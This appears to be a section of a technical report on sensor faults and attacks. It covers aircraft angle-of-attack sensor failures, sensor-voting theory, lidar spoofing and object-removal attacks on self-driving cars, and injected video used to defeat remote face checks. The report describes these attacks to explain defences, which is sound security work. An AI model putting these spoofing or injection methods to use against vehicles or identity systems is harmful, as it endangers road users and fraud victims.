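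Near 31,000 feet the co-pilot noticed odd speed indications and disconnected the autopilot. By then the computers' value for the angle of attack was 0.3° above the threshold, which had dropped to 4.2°. The protection lowered the nose, but the vanes could not move, so the measured angle stayed the same and the nose kept dropping. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the protection took over, the computers formally rejected the third sensor, which was the only correct one.

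The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. This worked because full back stick commands a higher angle of attack (5.8° when the dive began), and the frozen reading was still below that. This higher limit also falls as speed increases, which fits Airbus's later warning that in such a case even a full pull might not stop the nose from dropping.

For most of the next hour, a pilot had to hold the stick more than halfway back. The aircraft's fault display listed sensor 3. The airline's technicians suggested by text message that the crew check the three readings and, if necessary, switch off the unit that processed sensor 3. The crew switched it off, saw no change and switched it on again. The technicians then looked at the values and realised that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2. The computers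 had already rejected sensor 3, so they had only one accepted source left and changed to a simpler mode without the protection. The autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

The crew recovered by disabling the function that used the angle of attack, while a frozen sensor was still switched on and the computers were still rejecting the good one. People on the ground, who had access to the same three readings as the computers, identified the faulty pair. One clue was that two vanes had each stayed at a constant angle through a climb, a turn and a dive, which a working vane would not do. Comparing the two with each other would not have helped, because they differed by 0.4°, far inside the limit that the redesigned 737 uses.

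Within five weeks, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened again, and European regulators made the procedure mandatory. A later rule published by the U.S. Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain sensors and test the heating of others.

### How many sensors a vote needs

Suppose several sensors measure the same number without noise, and at most s of them are bad. A bad sensor may give any reading, and bad sensors may agree with each other.

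If up to s sensors can be bad, detecting a problem takes s + 1 sensors. At least one of them is good, so if they all agree, their reading is correct. With only s sensors, all of them could be bad and give the same false reading.

If up to s sensors can be faulty, recovering the true value takes 2s + 1 sensors. At least s + 1 of them are then good, so the true value gets at least s + 1 votes and any false value gets at most s. With only 2s sensors, s faulty ones could all give the same false value, and the readings would not show which half was right.

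The table shows which true values are possible for some invented readings, in degrees.

| Readings | If at most one is bad | If at most two are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | 2 | 2 or 5 |
| 2, 5, 8 | Impossible | 2, 5 or 8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | Impossible | 2 |
| 2, 2, 5, 5, 8 | Impossible | Impossible |

The first row is the Lufthansa case in simplified form. Three sensors are enough to outvote one bad one. If two are bad, the computers can detect that something is wrong but can't identify the true value. The A321's computers resolved the disagreement as if only one sensor could be bad. "Impossible" means that the readings contradict the assumed limit on the number of bad sensors, so a vote can sometimes reveal that this assumption has failed. It didn't on flight 1829, because a single fault also produces two sensors that agree and one that differs.

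Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) point out in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* that the same counts appear in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each symbol three times, the receiver can correct one error or detect two.

Noise complicates the count, because even good sensors then disagree slightly, so a small difference doesn't show that one is bad. Mishra and colleagues therefore test groups of sensors over a long time window, looking for a group whose readings stay consistent with a single estimate. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2019) proves that a simpler method for identical sensors is optimal, by its measure of how quickly the risk of a large error shrinks. The method averages each sensor's readings over time, discards the s highest and s lowest averages, and takes the mean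 of the rest. If s = 2 and the averages are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 9 and 9, only 2.1 remains. The method can discard good readings, but it never needs to decide which sensors are bad.

### Sensors that measure different things

Most machines have sensors for several quantities that change over time and affect each other. Engineers collect these quantities in a state x, which for a vehicle might hold its position and velocity. In the simplest models the state and the readings follow two equations:

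x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here u is the command to the motors, y is the list of readings, and the matrices A, B and C describe how the machine moves and what each sensor measures. The error e is always zero for a good sensor and can take any value for a bad one.

A system is observable if its readings over time fit only one state. A position sensor makes a vehicle's position and velocity observable, because the velocity can be calculated from successive positions. A speedometer alone can't determine the position, because it gives the same readings wherever the vehicle started.

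The voting rule then becomes a condition on observability. If at most s sensors are bad, the state can be recovered with certainty if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. In *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction*, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2015) call this condition 2s-sparse observability and prove the result for both linear and nonlinear systems.

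To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that removing some 2s sensors leaves the system unobservable. Then two different histories, P and Q, produce the same readings on all the remaining sensors. Split the removed sensors into two groups of s, and suppose the first group gives the readings P would produce and the second gives those Q would produce. The full set of readings then fits P if the second group is bad, and Q if the first group is bad. Each case involves only s bad sensors, so no algorithm can determine which history occurred.

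The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two histories each fit the readings with at most s bad sensors. Then at most 2s sensors are bad in at least one of the histories. The rest are good in both, so both histories must match their readings exactly. Since the system is observable from those remaining sensors alone, the two histories are the same.

When all the sensors measure one number, a single remaining sensor makes it observable, so the condition reduces to having at least 2s + 1 sensors. In other systems, that many may not be enough. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, describe a vehicle moving in two dimensions with eight sensors, two for each coordinate of its position and velocity. Removing both sensors for one position coordinate makes that coordinate unobservable, so one bad position sensor can leave two possible positions.

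### Acting safely without knowing the state

When the condition fails, a controller can keep every state that is still possible. Tan and colleagues leave out each possible set of s sensors in turn, find the states that fit all the remaining readings, and pool the results. If at most s sensors are bad, at least one of the remaining groups contains only good sensors, so the pool includes the true state.

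In the simulation, an attacker controls three of the vehicle's eight sensors and makes them imitate a false but physically possible motion. The controller ends up with four candidate states. The attacker can't create more by freely mixing true and false values, because a sensor's position readings that advance at a speed of 2 are inconsistent with a speed of 1.

The controller then looks for a command that is safe for all four. It uses a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the vehicle is inside its permitted region:

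h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

With γ = 0.05, the vehicle may use at most 5% of its remaining margin in one step. If one candidate is 3 units from a wall and another is 2, the command must leave the first at least 2.85 units away and the second at least 1.9. Among the commands that satisfy all such limits, the controller picks the one closest to the command the vehicle would otherwise have followed. In the simulation, the vehicle stayed inside its region even though the controller never identified which candidate was real.

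This approach needs only the limit s, not an estimate of how likely an attack is, which was a weak point of the lidar calculation at the start. But a suitable command must exist at every step, and there may be none if two candidates are close to opposite walls and moving outwards. The number of groups also grows quickly, from 56 for three bad sensors out of eight to 462 for five out of 11.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version. It splits the motion into independent components, lets the sensors vote on each one, and keeps every value that enough sensors support. It then plans for the worst combination of these values without checking whether that combination is possible, which makes it more cautious than necessary but still safe. In a simulation with five bad sensors out of 11, the original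 commands took the system out of its permitted region, while the faster controller kept it inside with a wider margin than the exact method. A simple majority vote would work if all 11 sensors measured every component, but only nine measured each one, so the bad sensors could outnumber the good. The safety guarantee assumes noise-free readings, and Tan and colleagues leave noisy ones to future work.

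### Recovery when most sensors are bad

A result in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) seems to contradict the 2s rule. Liu recovers the exact state of a simulated system when four of its six sensors are under attack.

The sensors in this example are unusually informative, because four successive readings from any one of them are enough to calculate the whole state. Liu calculates the state once from each of the six sensors and looks for a value that appears at least twice. The two good sensors give the same value and the four bad ones give four different values, so the repeated value is the true one.

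This works only if the false readings differ from one another. If two of the bad sensors had imitated the same false motion, there would have been no way to choose between the two repeated values. If all four had done so, the false value would have had twice as many votes as the true one. Liu states this condition and argues that an attacker would find it very hard to make the false readings agree, because that takes exact knowledge of the system and coordinated control of the sensors. A second method, which checks whether successive estimates follow the laws of motion, fails against the same kind of imitation.

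The 2s rule still holds because it covers any attack, including one by somebody with that knowledge. Liu also claims that the older conditions are stricter than necessary, but the supporting theorem shows only that the truth is one of several candidates. Ren and colleagues give the usual reason for assuming a well-informed attacker, which is that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Liu's method is more promising against independent accidental faults, because they seldom produce the same wrong answer.

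### What a vote takes for granted

The designer has to assume a value for s in these results. Ren and colleagues suggest basing it on what is known about each sensor's quality, or on how much protection the designer is willing to pay for. They also assume the same sensors stay bad throughout. If an attacker could keep switching between sensors, their estimator and the earlier ones they review could be wrong by any amount.

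A small s is easy to justify if faults are independent. If each of three sensors fails on one flight in 10,000 (an invented figure), two or more then fail together on about one flight in 33 million. But if icing also freezes two of them on one flight in a million, double failures become more than 30 times as common. This is a common-mode failure, and adding more sensors of the same type may not help, because the same ice can block them too. The satellite residual test in the previous section has the same weakness when one transmitter imitates every satellite.

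Before Flight 1829, a similar failure occurred on an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan, France, in 2008, killing all seven people on board. Flight Safety Foundation reports that water entered two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors during a rinse three days before the crash, then froze during the flight. Two sensors that freeze in the same climb are likely to stop at similar angles, so their false readings can agree.

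One remedy is to add a source that works on a different principle. The Airbus A350 compares five sources of airspeed. Four use probes that measure outside air pressure, and the fifth calculates speed from the angle of attack and the aircraft's weight, or from pressure sensors in the engines. If fewer than three sources remain valid, the computers reduce the automatic protections. They can also accept a rejected source again once its readings look normal.

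This system faced a common-mode failure on 28 May 2023, when the nose cone of an Air France A350 collapsed after take-off from Osaka and disturbed the air around several front probes at once. *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025), by the French accident investigators BEA, describes how the flight controls switched several times between their normal and reduced modes as data sources dropped out and came back. When the displayed speeds began to jump during the approach, the crew disconnected the autopilot and selected the backup speed. They checked it against a table of the nose angle and engine thrust that should produce a given speed. The table stopped at 210 tonnes and the aircraft weighed 248, so they extrapolated. They landed safely with all 323 people on board.

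## Lidar on self-driving cars: objects added and removed

Most self-driving cars combine sensors that work on different principles, as the A350 does for airspeed. Lidar measures distance most precisely. It sends out short infrared laser pulses in many directions and times the echoes. Software turns each echo into a point in space, and the points together form a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, called a point cloud. A detector, usually a neural network, then picks out clusters of points shaped like cars or pedestrians.

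### What an echo proves

If an echo arrives t seconds after the pulse left, the distance to the object is

d = c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two allows for the trip out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away, and an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

The formula is correct only if the light came from the lidar's own pulse and went straight to the object and back. The timing alone can't confirm either condition. In *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) point out that a basic lidar cannot distinguish a genuine echo from any other light that reaches the receiver while it is waiting for one.

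Researchers have used this to add and remove objects. In object injection, the point cloud contains an obstacle that does not exist. In object removal, the points on a real obstacle vanish or scatter, so the detector misses it. The obstacle calculation at the start of this report mostly covered false alarms. Removal is harder to guard against because the car has no suspicious detection to check.

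### Nine lidars compared

Early studies of these attacks relied heavily on one first-generation lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied three first-generation models and six newer ones. On the VLP-16, they could inject more than 6,000 false points in shapes of their choice, including a car and a person. Only about 2,000 points are needed to represent a real car close ahead. No other model they tested allowed this control. For example, one of the other first-generation lidars fires two pulses at a time, so its false points always came in pairs at the same distance.

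Many newer lidars randomly vary the time between pulses, a feature manufacturers introduced to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. It also keeps attackers from predicting when a pulse will leave, so they can't choose how far away a false point appears. Depending on the model, the randomness spread false points along the beam with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 110 metres.

The team simulated the effect on five detectors trained on the same dataset. Without randomisation, the detectors reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With it, their averages fell to between 16% and 34%. The choice of training data mattered as much. The team also compared versions of one detector design trained on five datasets. With randomisation, one version still reported the false car every time, while another reported it 10% of the time. The first version would report a car from as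 few as 10 points.

Timing randomisation was less effective against removal, which only has to destroy an object's shape, not create a new one. In an outdoor test, removal made a detector from Baidu's Apollo driving software miss five real cars for more than 10 seconds. The team also simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary vehicle. When removal began at least 18 metres away, the car crashed in all 10 trials with each of three lidars, one of them a newer model with randomised timing. The car never crashed with a fourth lidar, which checks whether the pulses it receives are its own.

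Sato and colleagues could not buy the private lidars that robotaxi companies such as Waymo use, so these results may not apply to them.

### A missing pedestrian at 60 km/h

Those experiments used stationary lidars or simulated cars. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reported tests on a moving car. A human drove it along a straight, flat private road towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, up to 60 km/h, and pooled the measurements by distance.

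Their headline result is that removal succeeded in at least 96% of measurements (not runs) at 60 km/h, until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. Twenty metres is roughly the braking distance at that speed, excluding the driver's reaction time. The team also tested a lidar that authenticates its pulses. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian with each lidar, under attack at 60 km/h and in the runs without an attack.

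| Distance to pedestrian | No authentication, attacked | No authentication, not attacked | Authentication, attacked | Authentication, not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |

The attack clearly worked on the first lidar. On the second, it clearly worked at long range, but at 20–30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. The two lidars also used different detectors, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from authentication.

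The same team then attacked a small vehicle that had a first-generation lidar and ran Autoware, an open-source driving program. Normally the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under a removal attack it drove into the inflatable car at 5 km/h. When the team injected a false wall, the vehicle, travelling at up to 15 km/h, stopped and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The test site did not allow higher speeds with the software in control.

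### Recognising one's own pulse

One defence is to mark the lidar's pulses and accept only echoes with the same mark. Some commercial models send two pulses for each measurement, with a varying gap between them, and reject echoes with the wrong gap. Like timing randomisation, this was designed to counter interference, and the marks are so simple that false light can match them by chance.

Nonaka and colleagues built a chip for a second mark, the relative strength of the two pulses. For measurement k the lidar picks a gap Δtₖ and a strength ratio rₖ at random. It accepts an echo with gap Δt and ratio r only if both are close enough:

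|Δt − Δtₖ| ≤ τ and |r − rₖ| ≤ ε

Here τ and ε are the tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio of their strengths does not change. A pair sent with strengths of 5 and 3 may return a thousand times weaker, but the ratio is still 5 to 3.

In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, this method preserved 73% of the point cloud under an attack that otherwise corrupted every measurement. However, the team worked indoors and applied the strength check to recorded data, so the chip has not yet run the check in real time.

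A longer code would be harder to match, but eye-safety rules cap the total laser power. Sato and colleagues estimated in the nine-lidar study that dividing the power among N pulses reduces the range to about 1/√N of its original value, so four pulses would roughly halve it.

Authentication can also reject false light without recovering the true echo it masks. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes a method for rebuilding the scene from the raw light signal, because false and genuine points look statistically the same once software has reduced that signal to a point cloud.

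Even perfect authentication shows only where the light came from, not whether it travelled in a straight line. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to fool a lidar using only its own light. If a pulse travels 8 metres to a mirror and another 5 metres to an object, then returns the same way, the lidar places the object 13 metres away in the direction of the mirror.

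In their outdoor tests, Autoware labelled a mirror phantom as a car with up to 74% confidence. In another arrangement, a real traffic cone disappeared and the software marked the space as free. When Autoware drove a test car towards the phantom at 8 km/h, the car stopped in every successful attack. The team did not drive the car at the hidden cone. All the tests took place in clear, dry weather.

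### Checking for shadows

A solid object blocks laser light, so it should leave a gap in the point cloud behind it, like a shadow. A false object may not leave one. One published check takes the points in the direction of each detected object and calculates what share of them lie behind it. If the share is high, light has apparently passed through the object, so the object is probably false.

This check works only if the attacker cannot produce a complete object. Sato and colleagues note that this is no longer true of the VLP-16, where an attacker can inject enough points to cover the whole visible surface of a car. The assumption is more reasonable for newer lidars, on which the researchers could not control the shape of the injected points.

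The check also works only if the road surface returns light. A film of water acts like a mirror and reflects the pulses away from the car, as Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*. In heavy rain, the number of ground points more than 12 metres away fell by over 90%. A false car on a wet road therefore has an empty area behind it, as a real one would. In their analysis, false cars 10 metres away or more had at most about 10% of the points behind them. Genuine objects can have 70% or more, so the check has to accept that much, which lets the false cars through.

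A related method looks for shadows with no visible object, which can indicate that an attacker has removed the object from the lidar data. On wet roads, it can mistake gaps in the data for hidden cars.

Capraru and colleagues also argue that rain lets attackers succeed with fewer false points, but their simulations only partly support this. Within 20 metres, the attack needed about 20 points in both dry weather and rain. Beyond 20 metres, two points were sometimes enough. In the heaviest rain, though, the attack on the lower-resolution lidar succeeded only 20% of the time, and the detector found real cars no more often than that. Rain also shortens the attacker's range.

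### Checking that objects persist

Real cars don't usually appear from nowhere or vanish between one scan and the next, so some defences predict where each object, or each point, should be in the next scan and raise an alarm if the scan differs greatly from the prediction. These defences rely on attacks being brief or erratic and genuine readings being steady.

Both assumptions can fail. The five cars stayed missing from the readings for more than 10 seconds, and the false wall stayed in one place as a real wall would. Genuine readings also fluctuate. According to Capraru and colleagues, a car 13 metres away may return from 50 to 100 points as the rain changes. Making the check stricter will therefore catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. A child who runs out from behind a van also appears suddenly, and the car must not dismiss the child as a phantom.

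Many detectors already combine several scans to improve their accuracy. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) added simulated attacks to driving data recorded by Waymo to test whether combining scans also protects detectors. It compared nine detectors and counted an object as detected only if the predicted box closely matched the object's position.

Detectors that combined scans resisted removal attacks better. In the widest removal attack, a detector that used 32 scans missed 50% of the targets, while a single-scan detector missed 77%. But the multi-scan detectors were also more likely to accept false cars. With the densest phantoms at fixed places on the road, a detector that used eight scans accepted 54%, compared with 32% for the same single-scan detector. A detector that reports a car on weak evidence is less likely to miss a real car under attack, but more likely to accept a phantom.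 Sato and colleagues had found a similar trade-off between detectors trained on different datasets.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a common training method contributes to the problem. Developers copy cars from one recording and paste them into others to give the detector more examples, which may teach it to treat inserted objects as real. Most detectors gave confidence scores above 0.7 to at least a fifth of the phantoms they reported. The score reflects how much a cluster of points resembles a car, and these phantoms were copies of real cars.

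Combining scans is also different from checking them against each other. One detector used four scans but relied mainly on the latest. A single falsified scan made it miss 47% of the targets, and four in a row made it miss about 90%. When the next scan was clean, the miss rate dropped to about 15%, even though the other three scans were still falsified.

The team therefore added a memory that predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied and compares the prediction with each new scan before detection begins. This is closer to an explicit test of the sensor. The memory helped the detector slightly in filling in missing objects, and removal succeeded less often in all six settings, though the drop was never more than five percentage points. It did not help the detector reject false objects, and injection succeeded more often in five of the six settings.

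### Comparing lidar with cameras and radar

Software can check lidar against a camera, which should show a car wherever the lidar detects one. This check works only if both sensors can detect the object, the attacker has not fooled both, and the software gives enough weight to the camera data. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of published attacks, removing an object from the lidar data can lead to a collision when the software relies mainly on lidar to combine the sensors' data.

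Zhang and colleagues included one detector that combines camera images with lidar. The simulation falsified only the lidar data, yet the detector reported 11% to 37% of the phantoms as real and missed 68% to 100% of the removed objects, depending on the setting. The best lidar-only detectors did about as well or better. This is only one fusion model, but it shows that having a second sensor is not enough to prevent these errors. Its developers trained it to find objects in unaltered data, which does little to teach it what a disagreement between the sensors means.

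A 2022 study led by researchers at Duke University, among them Hallyburton and Pajic, tested systems that combine camera and lidar data. Earlier lidar attacks did not defeat these systems, because the camera showed nothing where the phantom was supposed to be. But the systems failed when the phantom lay in the same direction as a real car at a different distance. A single camera measures direction well and distance poorly, so its image of the real car seemed to confirm the phantom.

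The study assumed that an attacker could choose the phantom's shape, which Sato and colleagues later managed on only one lidar. But they also found that the study had overestimated the errors in placing false points, so the attack would be stronger on that lidar than the study suggested.

Yahia and colleagues propose a monitor that checks for conflicts between sensors. But sensors can also disagree when there is no attack. At night a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects, and a simple monitor would discard the correct reading. They also tried a thermal camera, which did not show the phantom car and revealed the mirror that hid the cone as a cool patch on the warm road. They expect the thermal camera to work less well when the objects in view are at similar temperatures. Several of these teams recommend adding radar, but none tested it.

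### If doubt stops the car

The redesigned 737 MAX can keep flying with MCAS off when its two sensors disagree. A car in traffic has no equally safe default when its lidar and camera disagree, and Yahia and colleagues warn that it may brake hard for a phantom object because it can't rule the object out. If the car always stops when its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by causing a disagreement.

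The experiments support part of this objection. Both test vehicles stopped for objects that did not exist, and one remained stuck. They stopped because their software treated the false objects as real, not because it had judged the lidar unreliable, so a car that does not model lidar errors is already open to this attack. Modeling those errors gives an attacker a new way to stop the car, which is to corrupt the lidar data so obviously that the software no longer relies on it. In that situation, a car without such a model might drive on and hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, which is much worse than stopping.

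The blog post *Tricking LIDARS and robocars* considers such attacks unlikely, because there are far easier ways to make a car stop. That may be true of a prankster, but Sato and colleagues suggest in the moving-car study that an attacker might want to damage a self-driving service's reputation by making the technology itself fail.

When a car's lidar readings are in doubt, it can slow down and gather more evidence instead of carrying on or stopping immediately, then stop only if the doubt remains. Sato and colleagues recommend slowing down because drivers receive the same advice when they are unsure what is ahead. They also expect removal attacks to be easy to notice, because the affected part of the point cloud turns into random noise. Yahia and colleagues suggest reducing speed until later readings resolve the conflict. Neither team tested a car that slows down in this way.

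Indirect evidence suggests that slowing down would help against removal attacks. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h needs about 5 metres from 30 km/h. An attacker would have to keep the pedestrian hidden from the slower car for longer and at closer range. In the moving-car tests without authentication, the detector found the pedestrian in 22% of measurements at 10–20 metres when the car was travelling at 30 km/h, which would leave room to stop.

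However, the software must act on these brief detections. In one of the simulated crashes, the detector found the stationary car two seconds before impact but quickly lost it, and the vehicle drove into the car. A system that already treated its lidar as possibly wrong could give such a detection more weight.

Slowing down helps less against a false object that stays in place. More scans from the same lidar would only repeat the error, so the car needs a different kind of evidence, such as a camera image of an empty road or a remote operator's judgement. Until it gets that evidence, it may have to wait, which delays it as the attacker intended. Slowing early would at least avoid the sudden braking that Yahia and colleagues observed when a phantom appeared only a few metres ahead, but only if there had already been some sign that the lidar might be wrong.

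## Cameras: false light, false signals and replaced video

A car can check suspect lidar readings against its camera, but the camera's images may also be false. The term "camera injection" covers three kinds of interference that enter the sensor pipeline at different points, so a defence against one may not work against another.

### Three meanings of camera injection

An attacker can mislead a vehicle's software by shining light into a camera's lens. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) found in *Blinded by the Beam* that a fixed pattern of laser light made the software worse at recognising objects and disturbed how it combined camera and lidar data. The camera worked properly, since it recorded light that really reached it. The light left traces in the picture, and the team's detector, which runs on a small computer, identified these attacks with over 90% accuracy.

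Interference can also reach the sensor or its electronics directly. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions susceptibility to electromagnetic interference as one of the accidental hardware weaknesses that attackers use to falsify readings. The picture is then wrong even though the scene and the light are genuine, as with the camera stabiliser that reacts to a false tilt.

Finally, software can replace the video before an application receives it, even if the camera is working perfectly. China National Radio covered such a court case in November 2026. *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？* (马, 于 and 王, 2026) reports that two people used photos from a social media app to make videos of faces that nodded and blinked. When a shopping app tried to use the phone's camera, it received one of these videos instead. The pair logged in to other people's accounts, sold their delivery addresses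 and shopping-cart contents, and passed identity checks for paying customers. A court in Hangzhou ruled that they had infringed the rights of a large number of people.

### What a remote identity check tests

A bank that opens accounts online usually asks for a picture of an identity document and a photo or short video of the applicant's face. Software compares the face with the document. It also tests for liveness by checking that a living person is present, not a photograph or a mask.

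Holding a mask up to a working camera is a presentation attack, while an injection attack bypasses the camera. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, define an injection attack as inserting modified or forged media between the point of capture and the system or person that examines it. The guidelines add that comparing faces does not prevent these attacks. NIST requires face-matching software to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, but even a perfect matcher would accept a stolen video of the right person, because the face in it matches the identity document.

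Liveness tests give some protection, because injected video has to pass them too. NIST requires these tests to let through fewer than 7% of presentation attacks, but this figure doesn't measure how well they resist injection. An employee of a large Chinese bank told 马 and colleagues that the bank's system also checks image noise, lighting, texture and depth.

Such checks can expose poorly faked video, and so can a chance failure in the software that produces it. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes a man whom Spanish police accuse of making 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates by impersonating 30 people. His face-changing software failed briefly during a live video check, revealing his real face.

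### Why the picture cannot settle the question

Consider a model that receives a video v and nothing else. It has to decide whether v came from a live camera or whether somebody injected it. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(injected | v) / P(live | v) = [P(v | injected) / P(v | live)] × [P(injected) / P(live)]

Only the first factor on the right depends on the video. It is how often such a video would occur in an injection divided by how often it would occur in a live session. A flickering edge around the face makes the factor large. If the attacker injects a recording that is just like a live one, the factor is 1, and the video gives the model no evidence about whether it was injected.

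Suppose 1% of sessions are injections, and a picture checker flags 90% of crude fakes and 1% of live videos (the figures are invented). If every injection is a crude fake, a flag raises the probability of injection from 1% to about 48%. If attackers switch to stolen recordings of real people, the checker flags 1% of those too, so a flag leaves the probability at 1%.

If an added device check flags 80% of injections, whatever they show, and 1% of live sessions, a flag raises the probability of an injection to about 45% and a pass lowers it to about 0.2%. The device check does better against stolen recordings because its result depends on how the video arrived. A larger vision model would not make up the difference because the pictures don't contain the information it lacks.

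In practice, a significant share of injected material is stolen but genuine photos, videos or documents, according to *The Professionalization of Fraud*, a report from Entrust, which sells identity checks. Biometric Update's *Persona’s 2026 H1 selfie fraud report* summarises data from another vendor, in which attackers were nearly three times as likely to inject videos of real people as AI-made selfies. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) notes that more realistic face swaps have also made the usual liveness tests less effective against injection.

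In practice, replaced video often leaves some trace, such as a delay or a sign of repeated compression, so examining the picture is still worthwhile. But this works only if the attacker makes mistakes. An agent that needs to know whether it is seeing through its own camera also needs evidence of where the pictures came from, or another sensor to compare them with. A robot, for example, can compare the movement in its camera's pictures with the movement measured at its joints.

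### How common injection is

Official figures on injection are scarce. The UK's National Assessment Centre (2026) reports that criminals use AI to create fake identities for bank and mobile phone accounts, but it gives no figure for injection. *Digital identity fraud risks* (OfDIA, 2026), from the UK office that oversees digital identity services, describes an industry survey run in July and August and intended to inform an assessment due in November 2026. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is extending its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated documents. Those tests can measure how well products work, but not how often criminals attack them.

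The remaining figures come from vendors, who have an interest in the threat looking large. Entrust reports that the volume of injection attacks grew by 224% in 2026, while the rate grew by 40%. If the two figures cover the same checks and the rate means attacks per check, the number of checks more than doubled. That increase would explain more of the rise in volume than any change in the attackers' behaviour, so the rate is the better guide to how the threat changed.

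Persona analysed over 27 million fraudulent selfies and found that the vast majority were fairly simple presentation attacks. Injection therefore seems to be growing but is still a minority of the fraud vendors detect. Neither company can count the attacks it missed, and a stolen recording that passes every check looks like an ordinary customer.

### Testing standards

The main test specification is *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), from the European standards body CEN. It is provisional and initially valid for three years. After two years, CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full European Standard.

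*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), in the Swedish edition published by SIS, gives guidance on planning a test of whether a system detects injected data. The plan also has to include legitimate users, since a system could otherwise do well by rejecting everyone. The scope statement lists four exclusions, including presentation attack testing, which has its own standards, and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that store keys. A product that passes may therefore still have badly protected keys.

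ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft with almost the same scope as the European one. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by a testing laboratory, says publication is planned for 2027. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the new standard will probably grade attacks by difficulty. A pass would then mean that a product had resisted attacks up to a certain grade, which is more informative than a plain yes or no. The same article states that ETSI, another European standards body, already requires injection testing and documented evidence under its rules for remote identification.

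### Evidence from outside the picture

NIST requires identity services to use technical controls that increase confidence that a sensor is genuine, for example by looking for software that imitates a camera. *Virtual camera detection* calls detecting such software inherently challenging, because devices and software vary so much that no single clue is likely to be reliable. NIST also recommends, but does not require, that services authenticate the sensor or ask for device attestation.

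Attestation relies on a secret key in protected hardware inside the phone. The service sends a fresh random number, and the phone signs it together with a report on its own condition, such as whether it started with approved software. The service checks the signature against a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer. A valid signature proves that hardware holding a recognised key produced this report after the service sent the number. It does not prove that the video came from the camera unless the approved software protects the whole path from the camera to the service.

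Signed capture moves the signature closer to the sensor. The camera, or a secure chip next to it, computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that changes if anyone alters the data, and signs it:

signature = Sign(key, hash(image, time, random number))

If the signature is valid and the key has stayed secret, the image came from the device with that key and nobody has changed it since. The random number shows that the device signed it during this session. But a camera pointed at a screen also produces a valid signature, so the signature does not prove that the scene was genuine. The experts in Biometric Update's article think attestation in a camera's firmware is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, and many webcams and phone cameras have no such protection.

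The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a standard called C2PA for files that people edit and share. It defines a format for provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and what has been done to it. A C2PA file contains statements about its origin and editing, a hash that ties them to the content, and a signature. Someone who checks the file learns who signed the statements and whether the content has changed since, but must still decide whether to believe the signer. Many cameras don't create a record and many programs remove it, so a missing record is not suspicious by itself. The record can also be copied along with the file, so a stolen photo's valid record stays valid, much as a rebroadcast Galileo signal can keep its valid tags.

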